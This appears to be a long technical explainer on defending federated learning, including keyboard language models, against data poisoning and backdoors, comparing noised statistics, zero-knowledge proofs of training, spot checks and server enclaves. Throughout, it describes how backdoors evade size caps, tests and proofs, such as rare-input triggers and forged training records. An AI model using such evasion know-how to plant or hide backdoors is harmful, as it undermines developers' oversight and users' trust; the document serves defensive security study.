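Noised counts show common problems well. If 3,000 of 100,000 summaries are inaccurate, noise that typically shifts the count by one or two makes no difference. A failure that occurs only a few times is much harder to detect.

Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives the example of a system that sorts recordings into reminders, business meetings and alien encounters. It releases counts for the first two and withholds the third. If only one person has recorded an alien encounter, merely listing the category would reveal that somebody did.

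A simple version of the rule shows how common a category must be. Suppose one upload falls into a category and the system adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a common choice for this purpose, with scale $1/\varepsilon$. To keep the chance of listing that category at or below $\delta$, the system must withhold any category whose noisy count is below

$$\tau = 1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

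With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the threshold is about 23. According to Tandon, Google's system processes up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. In a batch of that size, a failure would have to affect about one recording in 4,000 to appear under this rule.

A reviewer who already knows what to look for can instead give Google's system a fixed list of categories, and it will report a noisy count for each one, however small. But a noisy count of 2 could easily mean the failure never happened. Collecting more reports helps because the threshold stays the same as the number of reports grows. A failure that affects one recording in 100,000 would be invisible in a batch of 100,000 but would have a count of about 100 in a batch of ten million.

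The language model's mistakes may be a bigger obstacle than the noise. If it wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 summaries, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, far more than 50 real failures. An engineer would normally open some of the flagged cases to see which were real, but the system is designed to prevent that.

Lagzdin and Ramage say that even a question designed to single out one user wouldn't reveal that person in the statistics. So the statistics also can't reveal a backdoor that affects only one person.

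### Testing adapters that stay on the phone

If a personal adapter never leaves the phone, only the phone can test it. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) tested personalised models on phones running Google's keyboard. They personalised the whole 1.4-million-weight model, but the same procedure would work for an adapter.

Wang and colleagues received results from more than 500,000 phones across all the settings they tried. Each phone set aside the most recent 20% of its stored text and measured how well the shared model predicted it. The phone then trained a personal copy on the older 80%, tested that copy on the same recent text and reported the change in accuracy. The server combined the reports into histograms. With the best settings, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points.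 One poor choice of settings lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points.

They also proposed a gate on each phone that would accept a personal model only if it met conditions the developer had chosen using these results. The gate can reject a single bad adapter, which wouldn't be visible in any total, and the developer doesn't need to know whose adapter it was.

However, a single phone has little data to base that decision on. If it tests a model on 1,000 words, chance alone will typically shift the measured accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, half the average gain that Wang and colleagues found. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), which describes Apple's work on personalised speech recognition, warns that results from individual devices are very uncertain and become meaningful only in aggregate.

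The gate also compares models on the user's own data, which is the wrong standard if somebody has tampered with that data. An adapter that learned from planted messages may score better when similar messages appear in the test. The developer could also send every phone a fixed set of safety questions to test its adapter, and collect noised counts of the failures. Those questions would cover only the problems the developer had thought of.

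### Triggers that nobody tests

A test can reveal only the behaviour that its inputs trigger. Andreina and colleagues acknowledge that a defender can't measure the backdoor success rate directly, because only the attacker knows which inputs to try.

Random testing gives a weak guarantee. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random inputs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. After a million inputs without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million. A keyboard that makes a billion suggestions a day could still make up to 3,000 bad ones daily.

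Exhaustive testing becomes impossible as phrases get longer. The keyboard model that Wang and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which can form a trillion three-word phrases. At a million tests per second, a developer could try them all in under twelve days, but trying every five-word phrase would take about three million years.

The developer would also have to recognise a bad answer. This is easy when a photo model labels a car as a bird. It is harder with next-word prediction, because more than 80% of the model's first suggestions are wrong anyway, and an attacker's phrase can look like one that users often type.

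Testing is much more useful when the developer knows what to worry about. For example, a reviewer can check what a keyboard suggests after the names of politicians, banks and large companies, and compare the suggestions with an earlier model's. An attacker who wants to affect many people without further effort needs a trigger that many people type, so tests on users' own text are more likely to include it. Backdoors aimed at a few people are harder to find.

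*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on an attacker who trains the whole model. A phone that contributes one update to an average has far less control, so the theorem doesn't show that a participant in federated learning could hide a backdoor this well. It does mean that developers can't expect an efficient test to detect every possible backdoor. The paper therefore discusses remedies that don't depend on detection, including proofs that the trainer followed the agreed training procedure.

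## The case for making devices prove how they trained

In federated learning, phones do the training, and each could send a proof of this kind with every update. The developer would publish a training program, each phone would run it on private data, and the server would reject any update without a valid proof that the program had produced it. The data would stay hidden, and so would each phone's update if the phones also used secure aggregation.

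Making devices prove how they trained would close a gap that proofs of size leave open, because a size cap accepts any small update, including one that an attacker wrote by hand. In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who starts from an honest update and alters it as much as a given check allows, to turn one correct prediction into a wrong one. Against a cap on overall size, the best version of the attack worked 90.5% of the time on a small image network, 33.5% on the language model BERT and 7% on a newer language model with 600 million weights. These results show that harmful updates can pass a size cap, although spoiling one prediction is easier than planting a lasting backdoor.

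An attacker who can't edit the weights has to act through the training data, which took far more participants in the Reddit experiment.

### What a proof of one training step covers

Take a model with a single weight $w = 2$, which predicts an answer by multiplying its input by $w$. The phone holds one example, with input $x = 3$ and correct answer $y = 5$. A training step has three parts:

- In the forward pass, the model predicts 2 × 3 = 6, which is too high by 1.
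- In the backward pass, the phone works out how the error depends on the weight. For half the squared error, this gradient is the error times the input, or 1 × 3 = 3.
- In the update, the phone subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. With a multiple of 0.1, the weight changes by −0.3, to 1.7.

To prove the step, the phone commits to its example and to every intermediate result. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden values satisfy

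$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = ex, \qquad \Delta = -0.1\,g$$

The server has $w$ and the multiplier because it sent them out, but it gets no information about $x$ or $y$. If the phone commits to an update of −5, the last equation fails. The number the phone submits to secure aggregation must also match the committed $\Delta$, or a phone could prove one update and submit another.

Each training step of a language model involves billions of such equations, too many to check one at a time. Most of them come from matrix multiplications. The proof systems rewrite each matrix as a polynomial and reduce the claim about a whole product to a claim about one randomly chosen point. Different polynomials agree at very few points, so a wrong product almost never passes the check.

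Other operations, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, have no simple equation. For these, the phone proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of 65,536 entries and splits each softmax input into five pieces so that each piece fits in a table.

Their system proves one step of adapter training, from the forward pass to the change in the adapter's weights. The large model stays fixed, but the proof must still cover the forward and backward passes through every layer. Adapters therefore reduce the work of proving training less than they reduce the work of proving size, which involves only the added weights.

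### How long the proofs take

The first practical proofs of training appeared in 2023 and handled only logistic regression. According to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proving took ten minutes for a model with about 1,000 weights, after roughly an hour spent on commitments.

Proofs of training for neural networks followed quickly. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each training step in less than a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, needed 22 minutes per step for an image network of similar size, and about 15 minutes in a later version. But Kaizen also folds each step's proof into the previous one, so a single proof of 1.36 MB covers all the training so far, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second.

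| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 10 million | Under 1 second | Not given |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | All steps so far | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | One adapter step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 5 to 13 minutes, with commitments | 2 to 4 seconds |
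| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's score on a test | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | About 1 minute, plus 2 to 3 to commit to the weights | Under 0.5 seconds |

Liao and colleagues measured the zkLoRA figures on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, which was enough for every model they tested. If a phone trained on 100 examples one at a time, proving all 100 steps would take an A100 nearly eight hours for the smallest of those models, which has 3 billion weights. The server would need just under two seconds to check each step, so checking 300 such phones would occupy one machine for more than 15 hours, unless somebody adapted Kaizen's folding to language models.

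Proving time falls more slowly than model size. Liang and colleagues found that proving a forward pass took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and about 16 seconds for one about a hundredth of that size. These times are for an A100 and exclude the backward pass.

Proofs can also cover the clipping and noise of differential privacy, which would show whether a phone clipped its update, but the published running time is discouraging. According to Liang and colleagues, a 2024 system called Confidential-DPproof took around 100 hours to certify private training of a classifier with 41,000 weights.

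The proof also covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that existing systems prove exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas processors train with floating-point numbers and round as they go. A phone could submit the whole-number result instead, but it would have to do that calculation as well as the floating-point one.

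Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of the actual floating-point computation is about three years from a working demonstration. Their design is for data centres and relies partly on a device that records traffic between the trainer's servers, which gives an auditor independent evidence of the run. An auditor would not have this evidence for a phone that trains alone, because there is no such traffic to record.

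### Proving a score instead

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the cost by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves how the committed model scores on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The cost is the same whether training took ten steps or ten million. (Their times add up separate measurements of the main operations on made-up inputs, so a complete system might be slower.)

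This doesn't stop a hand-made update, since an attacker can write one that scores well, but it fits personal adapters better. A phone that never shares its adapter could, in principle, prove how the adapter did on a set of safety questions, so the developer wouldn't have to trust the phone's report. The proof again needs hardware far beyond a phone's, and the result would cover only the questions asked. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

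### Spot checks on recorded training

Proof-of-learning, which dates from 2021, uses records instead of cryptographic proofs. The trainer saves checkpoints of the model during training, along with the settings and the order of the data. A verifier later reruns some stretches of training, starting each from a saved checkpoint, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Different processors round differently, so the match can't be exact and the verifier has to accept anything close enough. Within a year, other researchers had exploited that tolerance to forge records that passed the checks and took far less work than honest training. A more basic obstacle for private phones is that the verifier needs the training data.

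Su and colleagues try to keep the spot checks and hide the data. In *OPFL*, a committee of computers holds the data in pieces that mean nothing separately, and re-runs training steps on the pieces. One round works like this:

1. Before training starts, each participant commits to its examples in the order it will use them, and puts down a deposit.
2. After each step, the participant commits to its gradient and shares it in pieces with the committee, which checks that it matches the commitment.
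3. The committee picks some steps at random. For those, the participant also shares the training example in pieces, and the committee repeats the calculation.
4. If the two gradients differ by more than honest rounding would explain, the committee rejects the contribution and the participant loses the deposit.

The committee uses a trial run to set its tolerance for honest rounding differences. With only 20 trial steps, it later rejected up to 32% of honest steps when the text was longer than in the trial. With 100 trial steps, it rejected no honest steps and still caught every attack that Su and colleagues tried, including one by an attacker who knew the tolerance and optimised against it.

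Repeating only a random sample of the training steps makes the scheme practical. For a network with about 62,000 weights, Su and colleagues estimate that repeating all 5,000 steps would take 32 minutes, while repeating 1% of them would take 19 seconds. A recent zero-knowledge system would need over three hours, although the measurements come from different machines.

But the attack tests assumed that the committee checked every attacked step. If it checks 1%, a participant who cheats once has a 99% chance of getting away with it, and once was enough for model replacement when nothing capped the update. For somebody who cheats in 100 rounds, the chance of at least one check is

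$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Su and colleagues rely on the deposit to make up the difference. Their example sets a deposit large enough to deter a participant who skips work to save computing time, and they note that it is harder to choose an amount that deters people with other motives. A saboteur may gladly forfeit a deposit. If a phone had malware, its innocent owner would lose the money. Few people would put down a deposit to use a keyboard anyway.

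Users must also trust the committee in a new way. Under ordinary secure aggregation, their messages never leave the phone in any form, but here the messages behind a checked step leave in pieces, and enough committee members acting together could reassemble them.

### Training inside an enclave on the phone

Hardware can replace most of the mathematics. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments*, an enclave works on unencrypted data at close to the processor's normal speed, and the hardware keeps out other programs, including the operating system. Attestation lets a remote party confirm which program is running. Usually a customer uses it to check a rented server, but in this proposal the developer's server checks a program on a customer's phone.

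The phone would load the published training program into its enclave. The program would train the model, clip the update, mask it for secure aggregation and sign the masked result with a key that exists only inside the enclave. The phone would also send an attestation tying that key to the approved program. Without this link, an attacker could attach a genuine attestation to a fake update. An attacker who controls the rest of the phone could still stop the program from running, but couldn't change what it sends. These protections depend on the enclave resisting attack, and enclaves have known weaknesses.

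Memory is the main practical limit. A whole network may not fit inside the protected part of a mobile processor, so PPFL, a research system from 2021, trains small image networks there one layer at a time. This increased the device's processor time, memory use and energy use by up to about 15%, 18% and 21% respectively, which is trivial compared with the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof. However, PPFL was designed to hide updates from attackers, not to prove to a server that the phone had trained correctly. Training one layer at a time is also hard to apply to LoRA, which normally sends the error back through the whole model.

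OpenFL, Intel's open-source framework for federated learning between institutions such as hospitals, can run a participant's training inside SGX, Intel's enclave technology. Early SGX processors set aside only 128 MB of protected memory. According to the measurements in *CooperLLM*, LoRA training of a 7-billion-weight model needs about 24.6 GB, nearly 200 times as much. Newer server processors allow far larger enclaves, so a hospital could overcome this limit by buying newer servers. Phone owners don't have that option because phones don't have SGX.

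Android now has a roomier option called on-device AI seal, which Ang and Jiang (2026) announced in October 2026 in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*. It is a protected virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that separates AI work from the rest of the phone. A small supervising program beneath Android keeps Android itself from reading the virtual machine's memory. Google designed AI seal to keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system.

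Ang and Jiang list three kinds of service that can share the protected machine. The first is a database of personal context, drawn from sources such as emails, messages and calendar events. The second is inference, or running a finished model, which depends on a future link to Android's built-in model service. The third is AI agents that combine the two, for example to summarise a user's schedule. Controls on outgoing data are meant to let only the final answer return to Android.

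Training isn't on that list, and Ang and Jiang's account of these services doesn't mention attesting how a phone trained a model. But the underlying framework does support attestation in general. A protected virtual machine on Android can prove to an outside party that it is running the expected code on a genuine device, and Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) includes a section on the subject. We can't infer from this whether Google intends to use any of it for federated learning.

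### Correct training on false data

If the phone's owner in the earlier one-weight example replaces the correct answer, 5, with −64, the prediction is still 6. The error is now 70, the gradient is 210 and the update is −21. Every equation in the proof still holds. An enclave would sign the same result, and a committee that repeated the step would also get −21.

In this toy case, an attacker can pick any update and work backwards to a false answer that produces it. Real training gives the attacker less freedom, because clipping limits the size of the update and a keyboard's answers are words rather than numbers like −64. But all three methods can show only that the update follows from the data, not that the data is genuine. Su and colleagues exclude poisoned data from their aims for this reason and leave it to other defences. Poisoned data can still plant a backdoor if attackers control enough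 participants, as it did in the Reddit experiment.

An enclave is also vulnerable to fake input, because it protects data only once the data is inside. A phone's messages reach it through apps and the operating system, and an attacker who controls those can feed in conversations that never happened. *OPFL* makes the phone commit to its data before training, but this only stops the attacker from changing the data later.

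The obvious response is to demand proof of where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of adapter training to claims about the data's origin, so a verifier can check which batches the rules allowed and how the trainer used them. It also covers federated rounds. This could work well if someone trustworthy can vouch for the records beforehand. For instance, a bank could commit to its list of genuine transactions, and a trainer could prove that every example was on the list. But nobody keeps a comparable list of the sentences people meant to type.

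*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes watermarking photos instead. Each image carries an invisible mark computed from the time, the location and the identity of a regional server that records fluctuations in the local power grid. The mark also depends on a secret key that the participant shares with the checking service. To verify an image, the service looks up its own record for the claimed time and place, recomputes the mark and compares it with the one in the image.

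The service therefore learns when and where each checked photo was taken, which may be as sensitive to a phone owner as the photo itself. In return, it gets limited assurance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a match shows only that somebody with the key vouched for the context, not that the content is genuine. They also assume that the attacker lacks the key, but in federated learning the attacker may well be the participant, who has the key and can stamp anything.

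A keyboard could use a similar defense, with the touchscreen hardware signing each keystroke. This would stop malware from inventing text, but the phone would have to keep a signed record of what the owner typed and when, at least until it had trained on it. A proof could hide that record from the server. Signing would not stop an attacker from typing the planted phrase by hand on a genuine phone. A model that learns from incoming messages is even easier to attack, because anyone who has the phone's number can send it a message.

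## The case for moving training into sealed server hardware

A data centre has the memory and computing power that phones lack, so Google has moved the training there. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each phone encrypts some training data and uploads it instead of computing an update. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data, inside enclaves on Google's servers. Google Research announced the system on 2 October 2026 in a post of the same title, and Google already uses it to train Gboard models.

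Moving training into sealed server hardware gives up the original promise of federated learning, that raw data never leaves the phone. In 2024 Google's engineers proposed redefining federated learning so that devices control which programs may use their data and how those programs anonymise the results, wherever the computation happens. Users now depend on encryption and on enclave hardware, which has known weaknesses.

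Google moved training into sealed server hardware in stages. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes using secure server hardware to find words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. The general design comes from *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024). The system that analyses Recorder transcripts runs on the same key service as the new training system.

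### How a phone checks what will read its data

Google's server enclaves are whole virtual machines running on AMD and Intel processors that encrypt their memory. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), an attestation report typically contains a hash of the running code, signed with a key that the processor's manufacturer endorses. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes.

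Google publishes the source code and build instructions so that anyone can compile the code and check that the result has the same hash. This links the hash to code that people can read.

A phone can't check every server that will handle its data, because some of them may not have started yet. It checks only the key service, a program that runs in enclaves of its own and holds the decryption keys. The key service then checks the other servers. From start to finish, the process works like this:

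1. Google writes a training program and an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the program and the hashes of the server software that may run it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a transparency log.
2. The phone receives the policy and an encryption key from the key service.
3. The phone checks that the encryption key came from a genuine enclave, and that the log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
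4. The phone encrypts its data, ties it cryptographically to the policy, and uploads it to ordinary storage.
5. When training starts, an enclave asks the key service for permission to decrypt. The key service checks the enclave's attestation and agrees only if its software matches the policy.
6. That enclave runs the program. It can pass work to other enclaves after checking their attestation as well.

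Nobody can attach a more permissive policy to the data after step 4, because the data won't decrypt under a different policy.

To stop Google from quietly showing different policies to different phones, Eichner and colleagues use Rekor, a public log operated by an independent non-profit. The log issues a signed receipt for each entry, which a phone can check without contacting the log. Anyone can use the log to list every program that any phone would accept. In an earlier version of the design, each phone recorded the policies it accepted, so an outsider might have had to examine every phone to find them all.

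The log would not prevent Google from publishing a program that handles data badly, but it would leave public evidence. Phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor before accepting a policy. Eichner and colleagues describe this as a possibility that Google's production system did not yet use.

### What leaves the enclave

The program determines what is released, and its author is responsible for making the result anonymous. For Gboard, the program trains the model with differential privacy and releases noisy versions of it. An example policy in Daly and colleagues' paper includes a program that stops with an error if the total privacy loss would exceed a fixed limit.

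The noise works only if the developer can't collect many noisy versions of the same result. Averaging 100 copies, each with fresh noise, would cut the noise to a tenth. The policy can therefore limit how often a program uses each upload, and the key service records what each program has already done.

Crashes make this harder, because a long training run must be able to restart. Suppose a program trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206. The system lets it resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205. If it went back further, it would release the round-200 model again with different noise.

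The key service keeps these records in the same protected memory as the decryption keys. An operator who restarted the service to erase the records would also destroy the keys, making the uploads unreadable.

The keys also expire. If they last 30 days and the developer spends six days collecting data, the program has 24 days left to produce results. This limit is less reliable than the others because an enclave has no trustworthy clock. The key service takes the time from the machine's operator but never lets it move backwards, and phones reject keys whose dates look wrong. But Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could supply outdated times after the upload and keep data readable for longer than promised. Only the programs in the policy could read it during that extra time.

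### What Google gained

In the old system, a phone had to be available when the server needed it and stay available until it finished training. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model that way, 35.5 million devices were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one.

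With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Both versions trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million in total. The old system therefore used each contributing device 2.3 times on average, and the new one used most uploads only once. The six days cover only data collection, not training, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the 38 days. An English model gives a better idea of the speed, as it took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the model already in use.

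Having all the data before training starts also reduces the noise needed. Privacy loss grows when the same device contributes many times or at short intervals, and the old system had to use whichever phones were available. The new system had 11.8 million uploads for the English model and used 6,500 per round. Going through them all takes about 1,800 rounds, so the program could keep each device's contributions at least that far apart.

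| English model after 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributions from one device | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for the same privacy loss | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The last row gives the noise relative to the cap on each contribution.

Daly and colleagues then compared English models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. They measured privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy, which expresses total privacy loss as a single number, $\rho$, where smaller is more private. The best new model had a $\rho$ of 0.215, about a third of the existing model's 0.641. With both models, people typed at about the same speed and changed about as many of the keyboard's suggestions.

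These numbers convert to the more familiar $\varepsilon$ by a standard formula:

$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ is at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one.

The largest model that Google has trained this way has 10 million weights, which is no more than engineers considered practical on phones in 2024. Eichner and colleagues expect server enclaves to handle models the size of large language models, since the phone's memory no longer limits model size. Daly and colleagues think that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the enclaves and faster communication between machines. The experiments used as few as 14 machines.

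### What an outside auditor can read

Under the old system, a determined phone owner could inspect the software on the phone but could not check what Google's servers did. Now an auditor can read the training program, the server software that runs it and the key service's code without owning a participating phone. The auditor can check how the program caps each person's contribution, how much noise it adds and when it releases a model.

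Nobody outside the enclaves, including Google, can read the users' data. The operator can see which encrypted uploads each training round uses, but not what they contain.

The public record also omits anything that Google loads when the program starts, which can include settings, a proprietary model design and the initial weights. The auditor can see where the program uses this information, but not the information itself.

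Google can also keep one processing step private, as long as that step handles each user's data separately. Eichner and colleagues explain that the privacy guarantee still holds because, whatever the private step does to one person's data, the public program then caps that person's contribution and adds noise. If the private step could see several people's data together or remember anything between users, it could copy one person's data into everybody's contribution, and the noise would be far too small to hide it.

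These arrangements protect privacy well, but they leave a large gap in safety review. The privacy guarantee would still hold even if a private step rewrote everyone's text before training, or if the starting weights already contained a backdoor. An outside auditor can confirm that the finished model reveals little about any one person, but can't tell from the log what the model has learned. Learning that still requires testing the model or getting access to the company's private settings.

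### What an attacker's phone can still do

Moving training to the server appears to block the method Bagdasaryan and colleagues used for model replacement. Their attacker submitted weights, whereas a phone in Google's new system submits examples, and a published program on the server calculates their effect on the model. The program also caps that effect, so an attacker can't avoid the cap by changing the phone's software. This is an inference from the design, as Daly and colleagues claim verified privacy, not resistance to poisoning, and report no attack experiments.

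If the inference is right, Google gets much of what the proofs of size and proofs of training were meant to provide, while the phone does very little work. Even an attacker with full control of a phone would then only be able to poison its data. At the rates in the Reddit experiment, that attack would take 89,000 to 445,000 phones out of 17.8 million, compared with about 1,800 for an attacker who could submit any update. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a practical limit for poisoned data that would equal 17,800 of these phones.

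The comparison is rough because the Reddit experiment used a different model and no cap. The number for Google's system could be higher or lower.

The new schedule probably also helps prevent lasting backdoors. Each device contributed to the English model at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, so one phone would have little chance to renew a fading backdoor, though an attacker with thousands of phones still could.

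Differential privacy now also gives a usable limit against very small groups. Under this measure, the privacy loss for a group of $k$ phones is at most $k^2\rho$. In the earlier example, a backdoor would appear by accident once in a million runs. With $\rho = 0.215$, one phone could raise that chance to about one in 9,400, and two phones could raise it to about 1.7%. For three phones, the formula no longer gives a limit. This guarantee is stronger than the weakest one for earlier Gboard models, but it is far from covering thousands of phones.

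The calculation assumes one upload per phone. In the design that Eichner and colleagues describe, software on the phone tracks how often the phone has contributed, so the server still depends on separate checks that devices and apps are genuine.

Training can protect users' privacy and still produce an unsafe model if many of the participating devices are fake. Cheu and colleagues say that their key service does not stop anyone from adding fake uploads, and that differential privacy deals with the resulting threat to users. An honest user's data stays protected even if every other participant is fake. But a model trained mostly on fake uploads would learn whatever the operator of the fake devices wanted.

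### Enclaves that only combine updates

Other systems use server enclaves but leave the training on participants' devices. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest example, Meta's system, which trained a next-word model on a population of about 100 million phones. Phones join and leave at any time, and the server updates the model whenever enough results have arrived. This was about five times faster than waiting for a fixed group of phones and needed about an eighth of the communication.

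Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't suit this arrangement, because phones have to agree on masks as a group. In Papaya, each phone creates its own mask from a random 16-byte seed. It sends the masked update to an ordinary server and the seed to an enclave, after checking the enclave's attestation. The server adds up the masked updates. The enclave recreates the masks from the seeds, adds up the masks and sends the server their total, which the server subtracts from its own. The enclave does the same job as the committee of phones in Armadillo, without the extra rounds of messages.

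Huba and colleagues chose seeds because moving data into an enclave is slow. They estimated that copying in 1,000 updates of 20 MB each would take about 6.5 seconds, whereas 1,000 seeds come to 16 KB. The enclave therefore never receives an update, so it can't cap or inspect one. A compromised phone can submit any weights, much as it could under Google's original system. Papaya also assumes an honest-but-curious server, and Eichner and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify its processing.

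*Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for farms that moves only part of the work into sealed server hardware. In two deployments, small computers on site train a model and send their weights to an enclave in the cloud. Each participant checks the enclave's attestation before uploading. The enclave then combines the weights and adds noise.

One deployment used plant images from three sites in New York to monitor soil nitrogen, and the other predicted water loss from the soil and plants around ten weather stations in California. The enclave added less than 2% to the time each round took, because training on the small computers took much longer than the enclave's work. The noise had a larger effect, lowering the plant-image model's score from 0.85 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The weather model's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.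 With so few participants, averaging does little to reduce the effect of the noise.

Lei and colleagues leave poisoning out of scope because they assume participants use the model themselves and would only harm their own predictions. That is reasonable for a small group of research farms, but it would be a poor assumption for keyboards, where an attacker may control other people's phones and never use the model. Their experience also shows why Google needs a log. Each farm's software accepts only one particular hash, so any change to the enclave's program requires updating every participant at the same time. They suggest a public log to fix this.

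| System | Where training happens | What the enclave receives | Can a participant submit any weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papaya | Phone | A seed for each mask | Yes |
| Private Computation Space | Computer on the farm | Each participant's weights | Yes |
| Google's 2026 system | Server enclave | Training examples | No |

### Checking each contribution inside the enclave

An enclave that receives individual contributions could also check for suspicious ones without showing them to anyone. The most developed published proposal of this kind is CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues. Participants examine one another's models inside enclaves and report on them. Another enclave, on the server, groups similar reports so that a few dishonest ones can't decide the result, then drops the models it classifies as malicious and averages the rest.

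Rieger and colleagues argue that this design resolves the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them, and their tests support that for hospitals and similar institutions. But the design needs an enclave at every participant and assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Phone keyboards would not meet the hardware requirement because, according to Eichner and colleagues, phones with suitable enclaves aren't yet common.

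Google's system could filter out poisoned data, since its enclaves already decrypt each upload and can run any Python program the policy allows. Daly and colleagues don't propose doing this. They mention synthetic data and running finished models as other possible uses, and they hope to connect the training system with the one for Recorder transcripts.

The privacy rules would restrict such a filter. A check that looks at one upload at a time, perhaps alongside the current noised model, fits the rules for a private step. Google could then hide the filter's criteria from attackers, but auditors couldn't see them either. A check that compares users with one another, as most outlier detectors do, would have to be part of the public program. The privacy calculation would also have to account for it, because one person's data could affect whether the program kept somebody else's.

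Even a successful filter couldn't identify the phone that sent a rejected upload. It could exclude the upload and perhaps release a noisy count of rejections, but identifying the phone would reveal something about one person's data, which would break the system's privacy guarantee.

An investigation after release would be harder still. A reviewer who finds a backdoor in a finished model may want to search the training data for its source. But only programs on a list fixed at upload can decrypt the data, so a new search program can't read it, and the keys may already have expired. A developer could include an investigation program in the policy from the start, but it too could release only anonymous results. The reviewer might also want to retrain the model without a suspect's data and see whether the backdoor disappears. Eichner and colleagues designed the system to prevent this, because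 comparing results with and without one person's data can reveal that data.

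## Whether a small, ordinary-looking update can still carry a backdoor

False data can get past size caps, encrypted checks, proofs of training and server enclaves, as long as the resulting update is small and correctly computed. How useful these defences are therefore depends on how much harm such an update can do.

Early studies disagreed about whether a size cap stops backdoors. Lycklama and colleagues, who built the RoFL system for proving that a hidden update is small, ran their own attacks to find out why. They found that the results differed mainly because the attacks targeted different inputs, and caps protect common inputs well but rare inputs badly.

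### Common and rare inputs

In one simulation, 3,383 participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, with 30 taking part in each round. In the other, 100 participants trained a model to classify small photos, with 40 in each round. The attacker usually controlled one participant per round, knew the cap and adapted to it.

For the common targets, the attacker wanted the model to read ordinary 7s as 1s and label green cars as birds. The rare targets were 7s written in the European style and photos of one airline's planes, which the original photo collection doesn't contain.

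| Attack | Backdoor success, digits | Backdoor success, photos |
|---|---|---|
| Every round, common input, no cap | Over 95% | Over 80% |
| Every round, common input, suitable cap | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Every round, rare input, same cap | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |

Caps of 4 for digits and 5 for photos also stopped single-round model replacement, whichever of three adaptive strategies the attacker used.

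Stopping an attacker who took part in every round required a tighter limit on digits. A cap of 1 protected the common digits and a cap of 5 protected the common photos, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Caps of 10 for digits and 30 for photos were too loose, while caps of 0.1 and 1, respectively, slowed training because honest participants had to shrink their updates so much. RoFL's moving cap stayed between 0.24 and 0.86 for digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for photos, so a limit that works for one model may not work for another.

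The protection also weakened as the attacker controlled more participants. On common digits, the backdoor almost never worked when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of each round's participants, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%. On common photos, it worked more than half the time only when half of the participants were malicious.

Rare backdoors also last longer. When the attacker planted one in a single round without a cap, it remained in the digit model for at least 200 rounds. Honest updates almost completely removed the backdoor on ordinary 7s within a few rounds.

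### Why rare inputs are hard to protect

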